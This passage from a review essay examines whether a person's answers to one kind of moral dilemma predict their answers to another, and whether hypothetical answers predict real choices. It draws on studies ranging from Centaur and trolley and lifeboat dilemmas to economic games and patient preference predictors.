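Importance is relative to the person's own average, and relevance is 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose someone's importance scores are 1.2 for caring about friends and 0.4 for security. For a question about leaving a safe job, a language model might give caring about friends a relevance of 0 and security a relevance of 1. The selection scores are then 0 and 0.4, so the answer should reflect security even though the person cares more about friends overall.

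Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that a model's advice matched a person's priorities better when they gave it the person's two highest-scoring values than when they gave it all 19. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' finding that selected evidence can work better than a full record. However, Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured which values the advice expressed, and say they were not trying to predict what users would choose. Their approach also assumes that people apply the same values across situations, which they did not test.

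### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by training a language model on human choices instead of relying on prompts alone. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict each participant's next choice. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

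Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new participants in experiments it had been trained on, and on three experiments that differed increasingly from those. The first kept the structure of a training task but replaced its story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. The second added a third option to a two-option gambling task. The third involved logical reasoning, which the training data left out. The table converts the reported average loss per choice into the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model gave to the choices people made.

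| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| New story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Third option | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.19 | 0.15 | – |

Fine-tuning helped in every test, including six further types of experiment, one of which was on moral decisions. The specialised model did badly when the task gained a third option, so a model built for one task can fail after a modest change. Centaur's advantage on logical reasoning was small in absolute terms, and the researchers had no specialised model for comparison on that task.

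*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that predicts behaviour also explains it, since a model can reproduce people's choices without sharing the mental processes behind them. This objection matters less if the aim is only to predict.

In these tests on new experiments, Centaur typically reads a participant's earlier choices in the same experiment to predict their next one. The tests don't include that person's choices from other experiments. Success on a new task therefore shows that patterns learned from thousands of other people carry over to it, but not that one person's answers about kidneys would help predict the same person's answers about lifeboats.

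Attempts to add personal records have had little success so far. Peng and colleagues used the Twin-2K-500 answers to build twins on Centaur, which did worse than those built on GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest that Centaur's older Llama base model or the unfamiliar format of the records may explain this. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe a follow-up by Binz and colleagues on a larger collection, Psych-201, in which giving ordinary chat models a persona did not improve predictions of individuals' behaviour.

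## Studies of the same people across different kinds of dilemma

Asking the same people about both kidney and lifeboat dilemmas is the surest way to learn whether their answers to one predict their answers to the other. Few researchers have done anything like this, so most of the evidence on transfer between kinds of dilemma is indirect.

### A direct test

Suppose 200 people each judge 60 kidney cases on one day and 100 lifeboat cases on another. The researchers describe both kinds of case by the same features where they can, such as age, life-years and children, and vary each feature separately. They keep 50 of each person's lifeboat answers for testing and compare four ways of predicting them. Every method can also use other people's answers to both kinds of case, so the methods differ only in the information they use about the individual. The accuracies in this table are invented.

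| Method | What it knows about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Population baseline | Nothing | 76% |
| Transferred model | 60 kidney answers | 79% |
| Transferred model with a stranger's answers | Nothing (60 kidney answers from somebody else) | 75% |
| Lifeboat model | 50 lifeboat answers | 86% |

The kidney answers add three points to the baseline, while 50 lifeboat answers add ten. The share of the available gain that carries over is therefore

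(79 − 76) / (86 − 76) = 30%

The lifeboat model is needed for comparison because a gain of three points would be excellent if 50 lifeboat answers added only four. The stranger's answers are the same kind of control that He and colleagues used with their annotators.

The researchers could also fit the lifeboat model to one answer, then two, and so on, until it predicted as well as the transferred model. If that took eight answers, 60 kidney answers would be as useful as eight lifeboat answers for predicting lifeboat judgements. A developer could then decide whether to reuse old answers or ask a few new questions.

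With 50 test cases per person, the standard error of one person's accuracy is about six percentage points. The standard error of the average accuracy across 200 people is under half a point, which is small enough to detect a gain of one or two points. Repeating some lifeboat cases would show how accurate predictions for that kind of dilemma can be at most.

How well predictions transfer also depends on how the model uses the kidney weights. If everybody gave a life-year half as much weight at sea as in kidney cases, the unchanged kidney weights would predict choices at sea badly, even though the people who cared most about life-years in one setting would still care most in the other. A hierarchical model trained on people who had answered both kinds of case could learn to halve the weight.

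None of the preference-model studies described so far ran this test, though Kim and colleagues proposed a version of it in 2018. One obstacle for Wojtowicz and colleagues is that their program draws up a new list of dimensions for each topic: moral integrity and privacy for dilemmas, acidity and oak for wines, conciseness for chatbot replies. A weight on acidity can't be applied to a dilemma about a friend's secret, so the lists would need some common dimensions before anyone could use a person's weights from one topic in another. A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test for moral choices, though one may exist.

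### From trolleys to driverless cars

One experiment came close to collecting the data needed to test how well predictions transfer between kinds of dilemma. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019), 128 people in Denmark each made 84 choices about whether a driverless car should kill its passengers or the pedestrians ahead. About a week earlier, they had judged six traditional dilemmas in text form. Three were impersonal, such as pulling a lever to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The other three were personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

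Answers to the text dilemmas barely predicted the car choices. Each extra unit of acceptance in the personal dilemmas multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 1.14, which would raise a 50% chance to 53%. For the impersonal dilemmas, the multiplier was 1.00, meaning no relationship.

The analysis behind this apparent failure of transfer wasn't designed to test transfer. Frank and colleagues included the text answers only as control variables when predicting whether the pedestrians would die. Someone who would push one man to save five should sacrifice whichever group is smaller. The car dilemmas had one, two or four people on each side, so that person would sacrifice the pedestrians in some cases and the passengers in others, and we have little reason to expect them to favour either group overall.

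A better analysis would test whether people who accepted the sacrifices in the text dilemmas also gave more weight to the number of lives at stake in the car dilemmas. Participants as a group gave this number a lot of weight. The odds of sacrificing the pedestrians were 4.59 times as high with four passengers in the car as with one. If individuals differed in how much weight they gave it, the existing data could be used for this test.

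### From one sacrificial dilemma to another

More is known about how answers to similar dilemmas correlate. Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, had 1,010 people rate 12 dilemmas in which harming someone would save others. Each person's score was their average rating, on a scale from 1 ("not at all acceptable") to 7 ("totally acceptable"). The scores had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88, which is an estimate of how strongly people's scores would correlate with their scores on another 12 similar dilemmas.

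A high alpha doesn't require single answers to agree closely. If all pairs of items have about the same correlation r, and all items have the same spread, then for k items

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Solving for r gives

r = alpha / (k − (k − 1) × alpha) = 0.88 / (12 − 11 × 0.88) = 0.88 / 2.32 = 0.38

The same assumptions show how well a person's answers to some of these dilemmas would predict their answers to others:

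| Known | To be predicted | Correlation | Reduction in the spread of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | One other answer | 0.38 | 7% |
| Average of 11 answers | The twelfth answer | 0.57 | 18% |
| Average of 12 answers | Average of 12 other answers | 0.88 | 53% |

The reduction is relative to predicting the average for everyone. A person's average over one set of dilemmas predicts their average over another very well, because the peculiarities of individual dilemmas cancel out in both. But a system acting for somebody has to predict their answer to a single new case, and their average is much less useful for that. Even with an unlimited number of earlier answers, the average's correlation with a single new answer would reach only √0.38, or 0.62. A model that weights features separately might do better, since it needn't treat all sacrifices alike.

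Inconsistency explains part of the weak relationship between single answers. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, ratings of the same sacrificial dilemma a week apart had an average correlation of 0.66. If that also holds for these 12 dilemmas, the differences between people's answers to one dilemma divide into three parts:

- 38% comes from something that affects the person's answers to all 12 dilemmas;
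- 28% (66 − 38) is stable over a week but peculiar to the one dilemma;
- 34% (100 − 66) does not last a week.

This is a rough estimate, because different people answered different dilemmas in the two studies. The 38% may also be too high. All 12 answers come from one sitting, so a passing mood or a habit of choosing high numbers would make the answers look more alike. A second reliability estimate, which doesn't assume that every dilemma works equally well, was only 0.74.

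The same 1,010 people also answered nine pairs of yes-or-no dilemmas from a battery that researchers have used in at least 30 studies. Each pair has one version in which the harm prevents something worse and another in which the benefit is meant to be too small to justify the harm, such as torturing somebody to prevent a bombing that would damage only property. The subjects range from abortion and vaccine policy to killing the young Hitler, and vary much more than those of the 12 sacrifices.

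Here, people's answers to different dilemmas were almost unrelated. The median correlation between two dilemmas, ignoring sign, was 0.06, and the mean was 0.08. The reported alpha of 0.60 for the nine versions with large benefits implies a somewhat higher average correlation of 0.14, still far below 0.38. Yes-or-no answers lower correlations, particularly when nearly everyone agrees, so the change of subject may not be the only reason these correlations were low.

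A transfer test on this battery would need a population baseline, because most people agree on some of the dilemmas. In the versions with large benefits, 94% of people accepted the abortion and 94% rejected the harm in a dilemma called Hard Times. Always predicting the majority answer would be right about 76% of the time across all nine dilemmas.

Answers to the two versions of the same dilemma mostly correlated more strongly than answers to different dilemmas with the same structure. The proportions that Kunnari and colleagues report for torture imply a correlation of 0.51 between its two versions. Part of that correlation follows almost logically, since anyone who accepts torture to protect property should also accept it when more is at stake. Even so, a person's view of torture seems to predict their answer to another question about torture better than their general willingness to accept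 harm for a greater good does.

Kunnari and colleagues doubt that scores from the two batteries reflect the same disposition, although both are supposed to. The scores have reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.88, so measurement error would limit their correlation to √(0.60 × 0.88), or 0.73, even if both batteries measured exactly the same disposition.

### Accepting harm and caring impartially

Someone who would kill one person to save five seems to be following the utilitarian principle of doing the most good overall. The same principle requires giving a stranger abroad as much concern as a neighbour. If people applied it generally, their answers about sacrifice should help predict their answers about charity.

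*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire with separate statements about harming some people to help others and about impartial concern for everyone. In the general public, the two attitudes were essentially unrelated. Poor measurement is an unlikely explanation, because each attitude was related to other traits in its own sensible way. For example, people who scored high on impartial concern identified more with humanity as a whole. Among moral philosophers, the two attitudes were closely related.

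How well predictions transfer may therefore depend on the person. There is reason to expect consistency from a philosopher who has adopted a theory that covers both sacrificial dilemmas and donations to distant strangers. For most people, utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas would not be a sound basis for predicting large donations.

Caviola, Schubert and Mogensen (2021), in *Should you save the more useful?*, used this questionnaire alongside a different kind of dilemma. A volcano has erupted, and there is time to rescue either a surgeon with very rare skills or a long-term unemployed man, but not both. One group of participants rated whether they would save the surgeon first. Another group rated a government policy of giving priority to people who contribute more to society.

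Participants' attitude to harming some people to help others correlated at 0.23 with support for saving the surgeon and at 0.49 with support for the policy. Impartial concern predicted neither, with a correlation of 0.05. Attitudes to harm therefore helped predict judgements in a dilemma where people only have to choose whom to rescue, without harming anyone. A correlation of 0.49 reduces the spread of prediction errors by 13%, and one of 0.23 reduces it by 3%. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the two correlations may not really differ.

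Predictions can evidently transfer between kinds of dilemma in unexpected ways. The two halves of the questionnaire are linked in philosophy but not in most people's answers, while attitudes to harm and to ranking people by usefulness are linked in people's answers. Without data from people who had answered both kinds of case, researchers would have had to guess which kinds are related.

### From one economic game to another

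Economists have come closer to the direct test, because they often have the same people play several games for real money. In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2011), Blanco, Engelmann and Normann used an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing.

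The researchers used the ultimatum and dictator games to estimate two weights for each person, one for how much they dislike having less than the other player and one for how much they dislike having more. They then used these weights to predict behaviour across the games, with some success for the group as a whole but less for individuals.

A model can correctly predict how many people in a group will cooperate without being able to predict which ones. Suppose the weights imply that 30 of 100 people will cooperate, and exactly 30 do. If only nine of them are among the 30 predicted to cooperate, the model has done no better than chance at identifying them, because 30 people picked at random would also include nine cooperators on average.

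Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk had more encouraging results in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2019). They estimated social preferences from over a hundred choices per person and found three types: strongly altruistic people, moderately altruistic people, and people who dislike having less than others. Knowing someone's type substantially improved predictions of their behaviour in other games.

The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Blanco and colleagues measured each weight with a short set of choices in one game, so a single careless answer could shift a person's estimate considerably. Such errors average out across a group but make predictions about individuals less accurate. Bruhin and colleagues had far more choices, and they assigned everyone to one of three types, a strong form of shrinkage that suppresses much of the remaining error.

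The results of the two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bruhin and colleagues found that weights estimated separately for each person predicted little or nothing beyond what the three types did. In both studies, then, a coarse fact about a person, such as being strongly altruistic, helped predict their choices in a new game, but the finer detail of their estimated weights added little.

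All of these games involve dividing money between the player and somebody else, so they are more alike than a dilemma about a kidney and one about a lifeboat. Park and colleagues' digital twins failed in similar games, but that doesn't show whether predictions transfer from one game to another, because the twins were given none of the person's choices in any game.

### The same dilemma under a different question

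Changing how a dilemma is framed is a smaller change than switching to another kind of dilemma, because the facts of the case stay the same and only the question or the person's position changes. Framing effects are often large, but many of the experiments compare different groups of people rather than the same people under each framing.

| What changed | Who was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
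| One-off decision or general rule (Caviola and colleagues) | Different people | Support of 5.15 and 4.06 out of 7 |
| One-off decision or general rule, side by side (Caviola and colleagues) | The same people | Support of 4.57 and 4.33 out of 7 |
| Imagining oneself as passenger or pedestrian, online (Frank and colleagues) | Different people | 32% and 23% sacrificed the pedestrian |
| Imagining oneself as passenger or pedestrian, in a laboratory (Frank and colleagues) | The same people | 58% and 43% sacrificed the pedestrians |

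The laboratory figures are for people who had up to a minute for each choice. Another group had less than five seconds, and their figures were 55% and 32%.

Caviola and colleagues ran eight experiments with 2,310 people in all. In each one, people supported a controversial choice more as a one-off decision than as a general rule. The gap remained when the rule covered only cases exactly like the one-off decision. It also appeared in a lifeboat dilemma, where average support for throwing one person overboard to keep the boat from sinking was 4.55 for a one-off decision and 3.69 for a general rule.

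In one of the eight experiments, some participants judged whether a surgeon should get a kidney ahead of an unemployed person, while others judged whom to save from a volcano. Average support for the one-off decision was 5.13 for the kidney and 5.33 for the volcano. The averages were nearly the same, but no participant judged both cases, so the experiment can't show whether one person's answers would also be similar across them.

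Predictions about individuals can stay accurate even when the average rating shifts a lot. Suppose five people rate a one-off decision at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If each person rates the rule one point lower, a model can learn the shift from other people and predict all five ratings perfectly. If they instead rate the rule at 4, 6, 2, 3 and 5, the average still drops by one point, but the one-off ratings no longer predict who will support the rule (the correlation is −0.10). A study in which different groups rate the decision and the rule can't distinguish these two cases.

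When Caviola and colleagues showed both proposals to the same people on one page, 75% supported them equally, 17% preferred the one-off decision and 8% preferred the rule. The average gap in support fell from about 1.1 points to 0.2, mainly because support for the one-off decision fell. Many participants apparently could not justify treating the two differently once they saw them together.

One reason to present the two families of dilemma separately in a direct transfer test is that people who judge kidney and lifeboat dilemmas on the same page may make their answers match. The transferred model would then seem more accurate than it would be in ordinary use. Side-by-side answers may still be the better target for a system that should follow the views people endorse on reflection.

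People can also give different answers when asked whether an act is acceptable and whether they would do it. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) asked 240 students both questions, one directly after the other, about each of 15 moral dilemmas. On average, students judged the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time and said they would carry it out 51% of the time, so a student's two answers must have differed in at least 8% of cases. For nine dilemmas with no moral content, the average was the same for both questions.

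The direction of the gap depended on the victim. Different groups of students read versions with different victims:

| Potential victim | Judged the sacrifice acceptable | Would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 50% | 58% |
| Parent, child or sibling | 38% | 30% |

A model fitted to judgements could predict stated choices about strangers by adding eight points, but the same correction would worsen its predictions about close relatives. To get both right, it would have to give the victim's relationship to the person more weight when predicting choices than when predicting judgements. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) gives a similar example. Participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers when that would save more pedestrians, but they were not correspondingly keen to buy such a car, especially when they imagined their family in it.

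In Frank and colleagues' laboratory experiment, the same people judged the same 28 dilemmas from each perspective. The shift from 43% to 58% means that at least 15% of answers changed. Careless answers can't explain the shift, because they would mostly cancel out. The published averages don't show whether everybody became somewhat more protective of their own side or a minority changed completely. A researcher could use each person's 28 choices per perspective for a small transfer test within one family of dilemmas, by fitting a model to their choices as a pedestrian and testing it on their choices as a passenger.

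### Which kind of model transfers better

How well a model transfers may also depend on its form. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared standard economic models with flexible "black box" algorithms that learn from data with few assumptions. They used both to predict people's *certainty equivalents* for gambles. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money that a person considers as good as the gamble, such as $40 for an even chance of $100.

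The black-box algorithms predicted better than the economic models when the test data came from the same domain as the training data, but worse when it came from a new domain, such as a different group of people or a different class of gambles. A plausible reason is that flexible algorithms also learn patterns peculiar to their training data, which help only if they also hold in the test data.

Andrews and colleagues pooled people's answers, so their result doesn't show that one person's weights carry over from one task to another. It does show that the model that predicts best in one family can predict worse than another model in a different family. So the near tie between the weighted sum and the two-stage model on kidney cases doesn't show which would predict better on lifeboat cases. A researcher who wants a model to transfer should choose its form by comparing the options on a family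 left out of the fitting.

Andrews and colleagues also calculate a range that will contain the error in a new domain with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The calculation assumes that the old and new domains are independent draws from the same source. That may be reasonable when the new domain is another set of gambles, but it is hard to justify when the new domain is a lifeboat dilemma and all the earlier ones were set in hospitals.

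### General values or values that depend on context

A person's answers in different families of dilemma may be weakly related for either of two reasons. People may have general values that each answer measures badly, because they slip, waver or misread the question. Or they may apply different values in different settings, in which case the term λ in Ben-David and colleagues' error bound is large.

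The two readings predict different results:

| Observation | General values, badly measured | Values that depend on context |
|---|---|---|
| More kidney answers from the person | Lifeboat predictions keep improving | Lifeboat predictions soon stop improving |
| A few lifeboat answers | Add little to many kidney answers | Add a lot to many kidney answers |
| Lifeboat answers that the kidney model got wrong | Often change when the person judges the case again | Mostly stay the same |
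| Correlation between long tests in the two families | About as high as the tests' reliability allows | Well below that |

The last comparison would be easy to make. If two 12-item tests, each with a reliability of 0.88, measure the same value, people's scores on them should correlate at about 0.88. If the tests measure two values that correlate at only 0.3, the scores should correlate at about 0.3 × 0.88, or 0.26. Several hundred participants would be more than enough to tell these two cases apart.

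The evidence partly supports each reading. By the rough estimate above, 34% of the differences between people on a sacrificial dilemma do not last a week, so bad measurement is a problem. But another 28% is stable and specific to that dilemma, so answers to other dilemmas would not reveal it. Bruhin and colleagues' success with many choices per person supports the general-values reading, at least for coarse tendencies and closely related games. The independence of harm and impartial concern is hard to explain by bad measurement, and suggests that some families of dilemma share very little that could transfer.

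Evidence that context affects moral judgement in general does not show how well predictions about one person transfer between kinds of dilemma. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) collected judgements from 101 people on 300 short scenarios, which placed each of six actions, such as stealing, lying out of self-interest and killing to protect someone, in 50 contexts. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night; 59% supported the action, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him.

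Morlat and colleagues grouped the scenarios for each action by pattern of judgement. A language model then listed features that distinguish the groups, such as whether the attacker is armed, and a program learned how much each feature matters. The program's predictions matched the majority judgement in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for language models asked directly.

These results show that people judge the same action differently in different contexts, which would happen even if their values were fixed. Someone who always gives self-defence the same weight will approve of shooting an armed attacker and condemn shooting a lost hiker. For transfer, the relevant kind of context dependence is a change in the weights themselves, such as self-defence counting for more on a farm than in a city. Because the program predicts majority judgements, it also can't show whether contexts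 affect some people differently from others.

Differences in what people believe about a case can look like differences in values. In one of the yes-or-no dilemmas, a soldier at a checkpoint suspects that an approaching person is carrying a bomb. A participant who would kill to save many lives may refuse to shoot because the suspicion seems weak. Kunnari and colleagues also found that 28% of people accepted torture to prevent a bombing that would only damage property, and suspect that some of them imagined a greater danger than the text described. A model given only the text would represent such people as valuing lives differently in different settings. To find out whether they do, researchers would also have to ask participants what they expected to happen in each case.

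## From hypothetical answers to real decisions

Apart from the economic games, almost every case so far has been hypothetical. Participants' answers about who should get a kidney, for example, did not decide which real patients got one. A system that acts for someone has to predict what that person would do, or would want done, when the consequences are real.

As with framing effects, a shift in the average answer wouldn't show whether predictions about individuals still hold. To find out, researchers have to follow the same people from hypothetical answers to a real decision, and few have done so.

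### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, had students read ten hypothetical dilemmas and rate how appropriate it would be to harm someone to prevent a greater harm, from 1 ("absolutely inappropriate") to 5 ("absolutely appropriate"). One to two weeks later, 192 of the students came one at a time to a laboratory with two cages connected to an electric shock machine. An experimenter explained that five mice in one cage would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to a single mouse in the other cage. No mouse actually got a shock. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse dilemma and said what they would do.

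Of the students who faced real cages, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who imagined them. In the imagined version, each extra point in a student's average rating of the sacrifices multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14. In the real version, the multiplier was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The table converts these figures into rough probabilities, assuming that students with an average rating of 3, close to the mean, pressed at the same rate as their group as a whole.

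| Average rating of the ten sacrifices | Probability of pressing, imagined mice | Probability of pressing, real mice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 74% |
| 3 | 66% | 84% |
| 5 | 90% | 91% |

Even a student who rejected all ten sacrifices as strongly as possible would probably press the real button. The best guess is therefore that every student presses it, which is also the population baseline's prediction. This would be true even if the multiplier for the real choice were 2.14, because that student's probability of pressing would then be about 53%. Because each student made only one choice and a large majority pressed the button, the experiment could hardly have shown that personal information improves accuracy.

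The ratings did help to predict how students felt about the real choice. Each extra point was associated with 0.6 points less doubt and 0.7 points less discomfort on seven-point scales. These feelings matter if a system should do what a person would want, because someone who presses the button very reluctantly might not want a system to press it for them. Bostyn and colleagues did not ask whether students would want that.

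Students were 55% sure on average that no mouse would get a shock, so the choice was only partly real to them. Leaving out the 12 students who were completely sure did not change the conclusions.

### What the critics found

Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour. In *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, Evans and Brandt (2019) object that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't establish a difference between the groups. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real-life multiplier, which includes both 1 (no relationship) and the 2.14 from the imagined version.

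In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that the experiment had too few participants for this test, but they maintain that the real-life group was large enough on its own, with a 97% chance of detecting a relationship as strong as the hypothetical one. The width of the interval suggests the chance was much lower. Only about 31 students did not press the real button, so there was little variation to predict.

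Timing may also explain part of the gap. The students who imagined the mice apparently did so in the same sitting as they gave the ten ratings, while the others made their choice at least a week later. Ratings of sacrificial dilemmas change a good deal within a week, so the ratings would probably have predicted the later choices somewhat less well even if both groups had only imagined the mice.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) instead took the students' rating of how appropriate each sacrifice would be and subtracted their rating of how appropriate it would be to refuse. The difference had a borderline relationship with the real choice, significant only on a one-tailed test. Bostyn and Roets reply that the subtraction discards information, since someone who rates both options at 5 gets the same score as someone who rates both at 1. With either measure, any relationship in these data is weak.

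Bostyn and colleagues describe the shift from 66% to 84% as a move towards consequentialist decisions, in which people judge an act by its results. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* argues that this label assumes a way of reasoning that nobody tested, and that people may simply be more willing to act when the situation is real. A model could learn such a general willingness from other people's real choices.

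### Shocks to people and lost bonuses

Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the mouse experiment was not the first of its kind. In their earlier experiments, people made decisions about real outcomes, such as charitable donations. But those decisions took away a benefit, whereas trolley dilemmas involve inflicting harm.

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants across two studies decided whether to let two people receive real, painful electric shocks or to have a third person receive one instead. All three were working with the researchers and had agreed to the shocks. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted what they did. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". The two studies had over four times as many participants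 as faced the real mice, so they are better evidence that a link exists, but they still don't show that it makes predictions about individuals much more accurate.

Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain fairly. Bostyn reports that a participant's first decision did not predict the second, although two thirds of people repeated their choice. That many would repeat it by chance if, in each round, 79% of people chose the more popular option and the two choices were unrelated (0.79² + 0.21² = 0.67).

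These switches differ from the lapses that lower test-retest agreement. One participant explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." That person may have been following a fixed rule of taking turns. A model fitted to one-off dilemmas would have no weight for who has already suffered, just as the kidney model had none for the helmsman's promise.

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) tested whether the link between hypothetical answers and real decisions lasts for years. Dickinson recruited 301 people who had judged six hypothetical trolley cases four to five years earlier. He gave them 15 new cases in which the trolley threatened other participants' $1 bonuses instead of people. Pulling a lever would divert the trolley to the side track, destroying the bonuses there and saving those on the main track. Dickinson then picked a case and a group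 of participants at random, and one member's decision determined which of the others lost their bonus.

People who had minimised deaths in the old cases were more likely to minimise lost bonuses in the new ones (one-tailed p = 0.003). Those who had failed to pull the lever when pulling it would save lives were also more likely to do the equivalent with bonuses (one-tailed p = 0.035), but only 14 people did this. Any link lasting four years is notable, given how much answers change within a week. It may still be of little use for prediction, because 87% of participants minimised the losses in every case where both tracks had at least one bonus and the numbers were unequal. As with the mice, predicting the same behaviour for everyone would usually be right.

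People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a first intuition, were less likely to be consistently utilitarian in the hypothetical cases but more likely to be so with real bonuses. A model that learned this relationship from the hypothetical cases would predict the opposite of what happened with real bonuses. It is impossible to tell whether the relationship reversed because the choice was real or because the stakes dropped from a life to a dollar, since both changed at once.

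Real money can also tempt people. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) found that people were more willing to harm others for profit when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. A person might prefer that a system acting on their values follow their hypothetical answer, so predictive accuracy can't settle which answer the system should follow.

### More realistic vehicle dilemmas

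Researchers can't stage fatal car crashes to study moral decisions, but they can make hypothetical ones more vivid. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, presented traffic dilemmas as either black-and-white drawings or 3D colour animations. Participants judged what an automated vehicle should do and how relevant various features were. With the animations, they gave more importance to physical damage to people and to vulnerability, and less to protecting the car.

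A change like this can reverse the predicted choice for the same crash. Suppose swerving would avoid one unit of injury but cause two units of damage to the car. If a person's judgements of drawings give weights of 1.0 for injury and 0.6 for car damage, the damage counts for 1.2 against 1.0 for the injury, and the model predicts that the person would not want the car to swerve. If the same person's judgements of animations give weights of 1.3 and 0.4, the damage counts for 0.8 against 1.3, and the model predicts that they would want it to swerve.

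The animations also prompted a larger share of participants to propose features that the researchers had not listed, although the total number of proposals was similar. That could help with the problem of missing features. But the two formats differed in movement, colour, depth and background detail, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. It also measured what participants as a group considered relevant, and didn't test whether a model fitted to one person's answers about drawings would predict the same person's answers about animations.

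Familiarity may matter as much as vividness. In standard trolley cases, people's judgements depend on the role of the person who acts. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) found in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* that this effect reversed when they moved the same structure to a more familiar setting. In *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, participants found dilemmas based on historic events more plausible than trolley cases and took them more seriously. Judgements of such realistic cases may predict real choices better, but greater engagement alone doesn't prove it.

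### Predicting what a patient would want

Medicine already relies on predictions about individuals. When patients can no longer decide for themselves, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most patients have left no written instructions, and that existing instructions often don't fit the situation. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, even if the surrogate would prefer something else. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if able to decide, and a moral claim, that the answer should determine the decision.

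Relatives often mispredict what a patient would want. A 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that surrogates were right about 68% of the time. The studies behind this figure compared surrogates' predictions with what patients said they would want in hypothetical situations, not with choices made during a real illness.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. A coin toss between accepting and refusing a treatment would be right half the time, so relatives who are right 68% of the time do better than chance. Predicting the majority's choice for every patient can be harder to beat. If 75% of patients would refuse a treatment, that method would be right more often than the relatives. If opinion were evenly divided, the relatives would beat it by 18 points.

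The *patient preference predictor* would use this kind of population information. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences in hypothetical medical situations. A statistical model would then use characteristics such as age, education and religious affiliation to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

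Critics object that this would base the decision on what similar people want, when respecting patients means following their own values. In 2024 Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, the P4. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues against the proposal and describes the P4 as a language model fine-tuned on a patient's digital footprint, such as their social media activity. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends personalised prediction, citing surrogates' errors and the stress of deciding for a loved one.

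A brief search found no test of a P4's accuracy from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The closest evidence is discouraging but indirect. In the experiment by Di Cursi and colleagues, Facebook posts did not consistently help language models predict people's answers to personality questions. Most people's posts contain no decisions about ventilators or feeding tubes, so a P4 would usually have to transfer from everyday remarks to a very different kind of dilemma. Newer models given long interviews do better on survey questions, but an interview has to take place while the patient can still talk, when someone could also ask about treatment.

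### When nobody can check the answer

Researchers can't check a prediction of what an incapacitated patient would want, because the patient can't tell them. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* observes that predictions matter most when no treatment is medically superior and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh risks and benefits. In such cases, even a good recovery doesn't show that a prediction was right, because the patient might still have preferred to refuse treatment.

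Researchers could test the P4 on people who can still answer, as they have done with relatives. They would withhold a person's treatment preferences from the P4 and the relative, then compare how well each predicts them against the population baseline. This would at least show whether the personal data improve the predictions. But preferences can change with illness, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. A model that predicts what a healthy person says about a future illness may therefore not predict what that person would want once ill.

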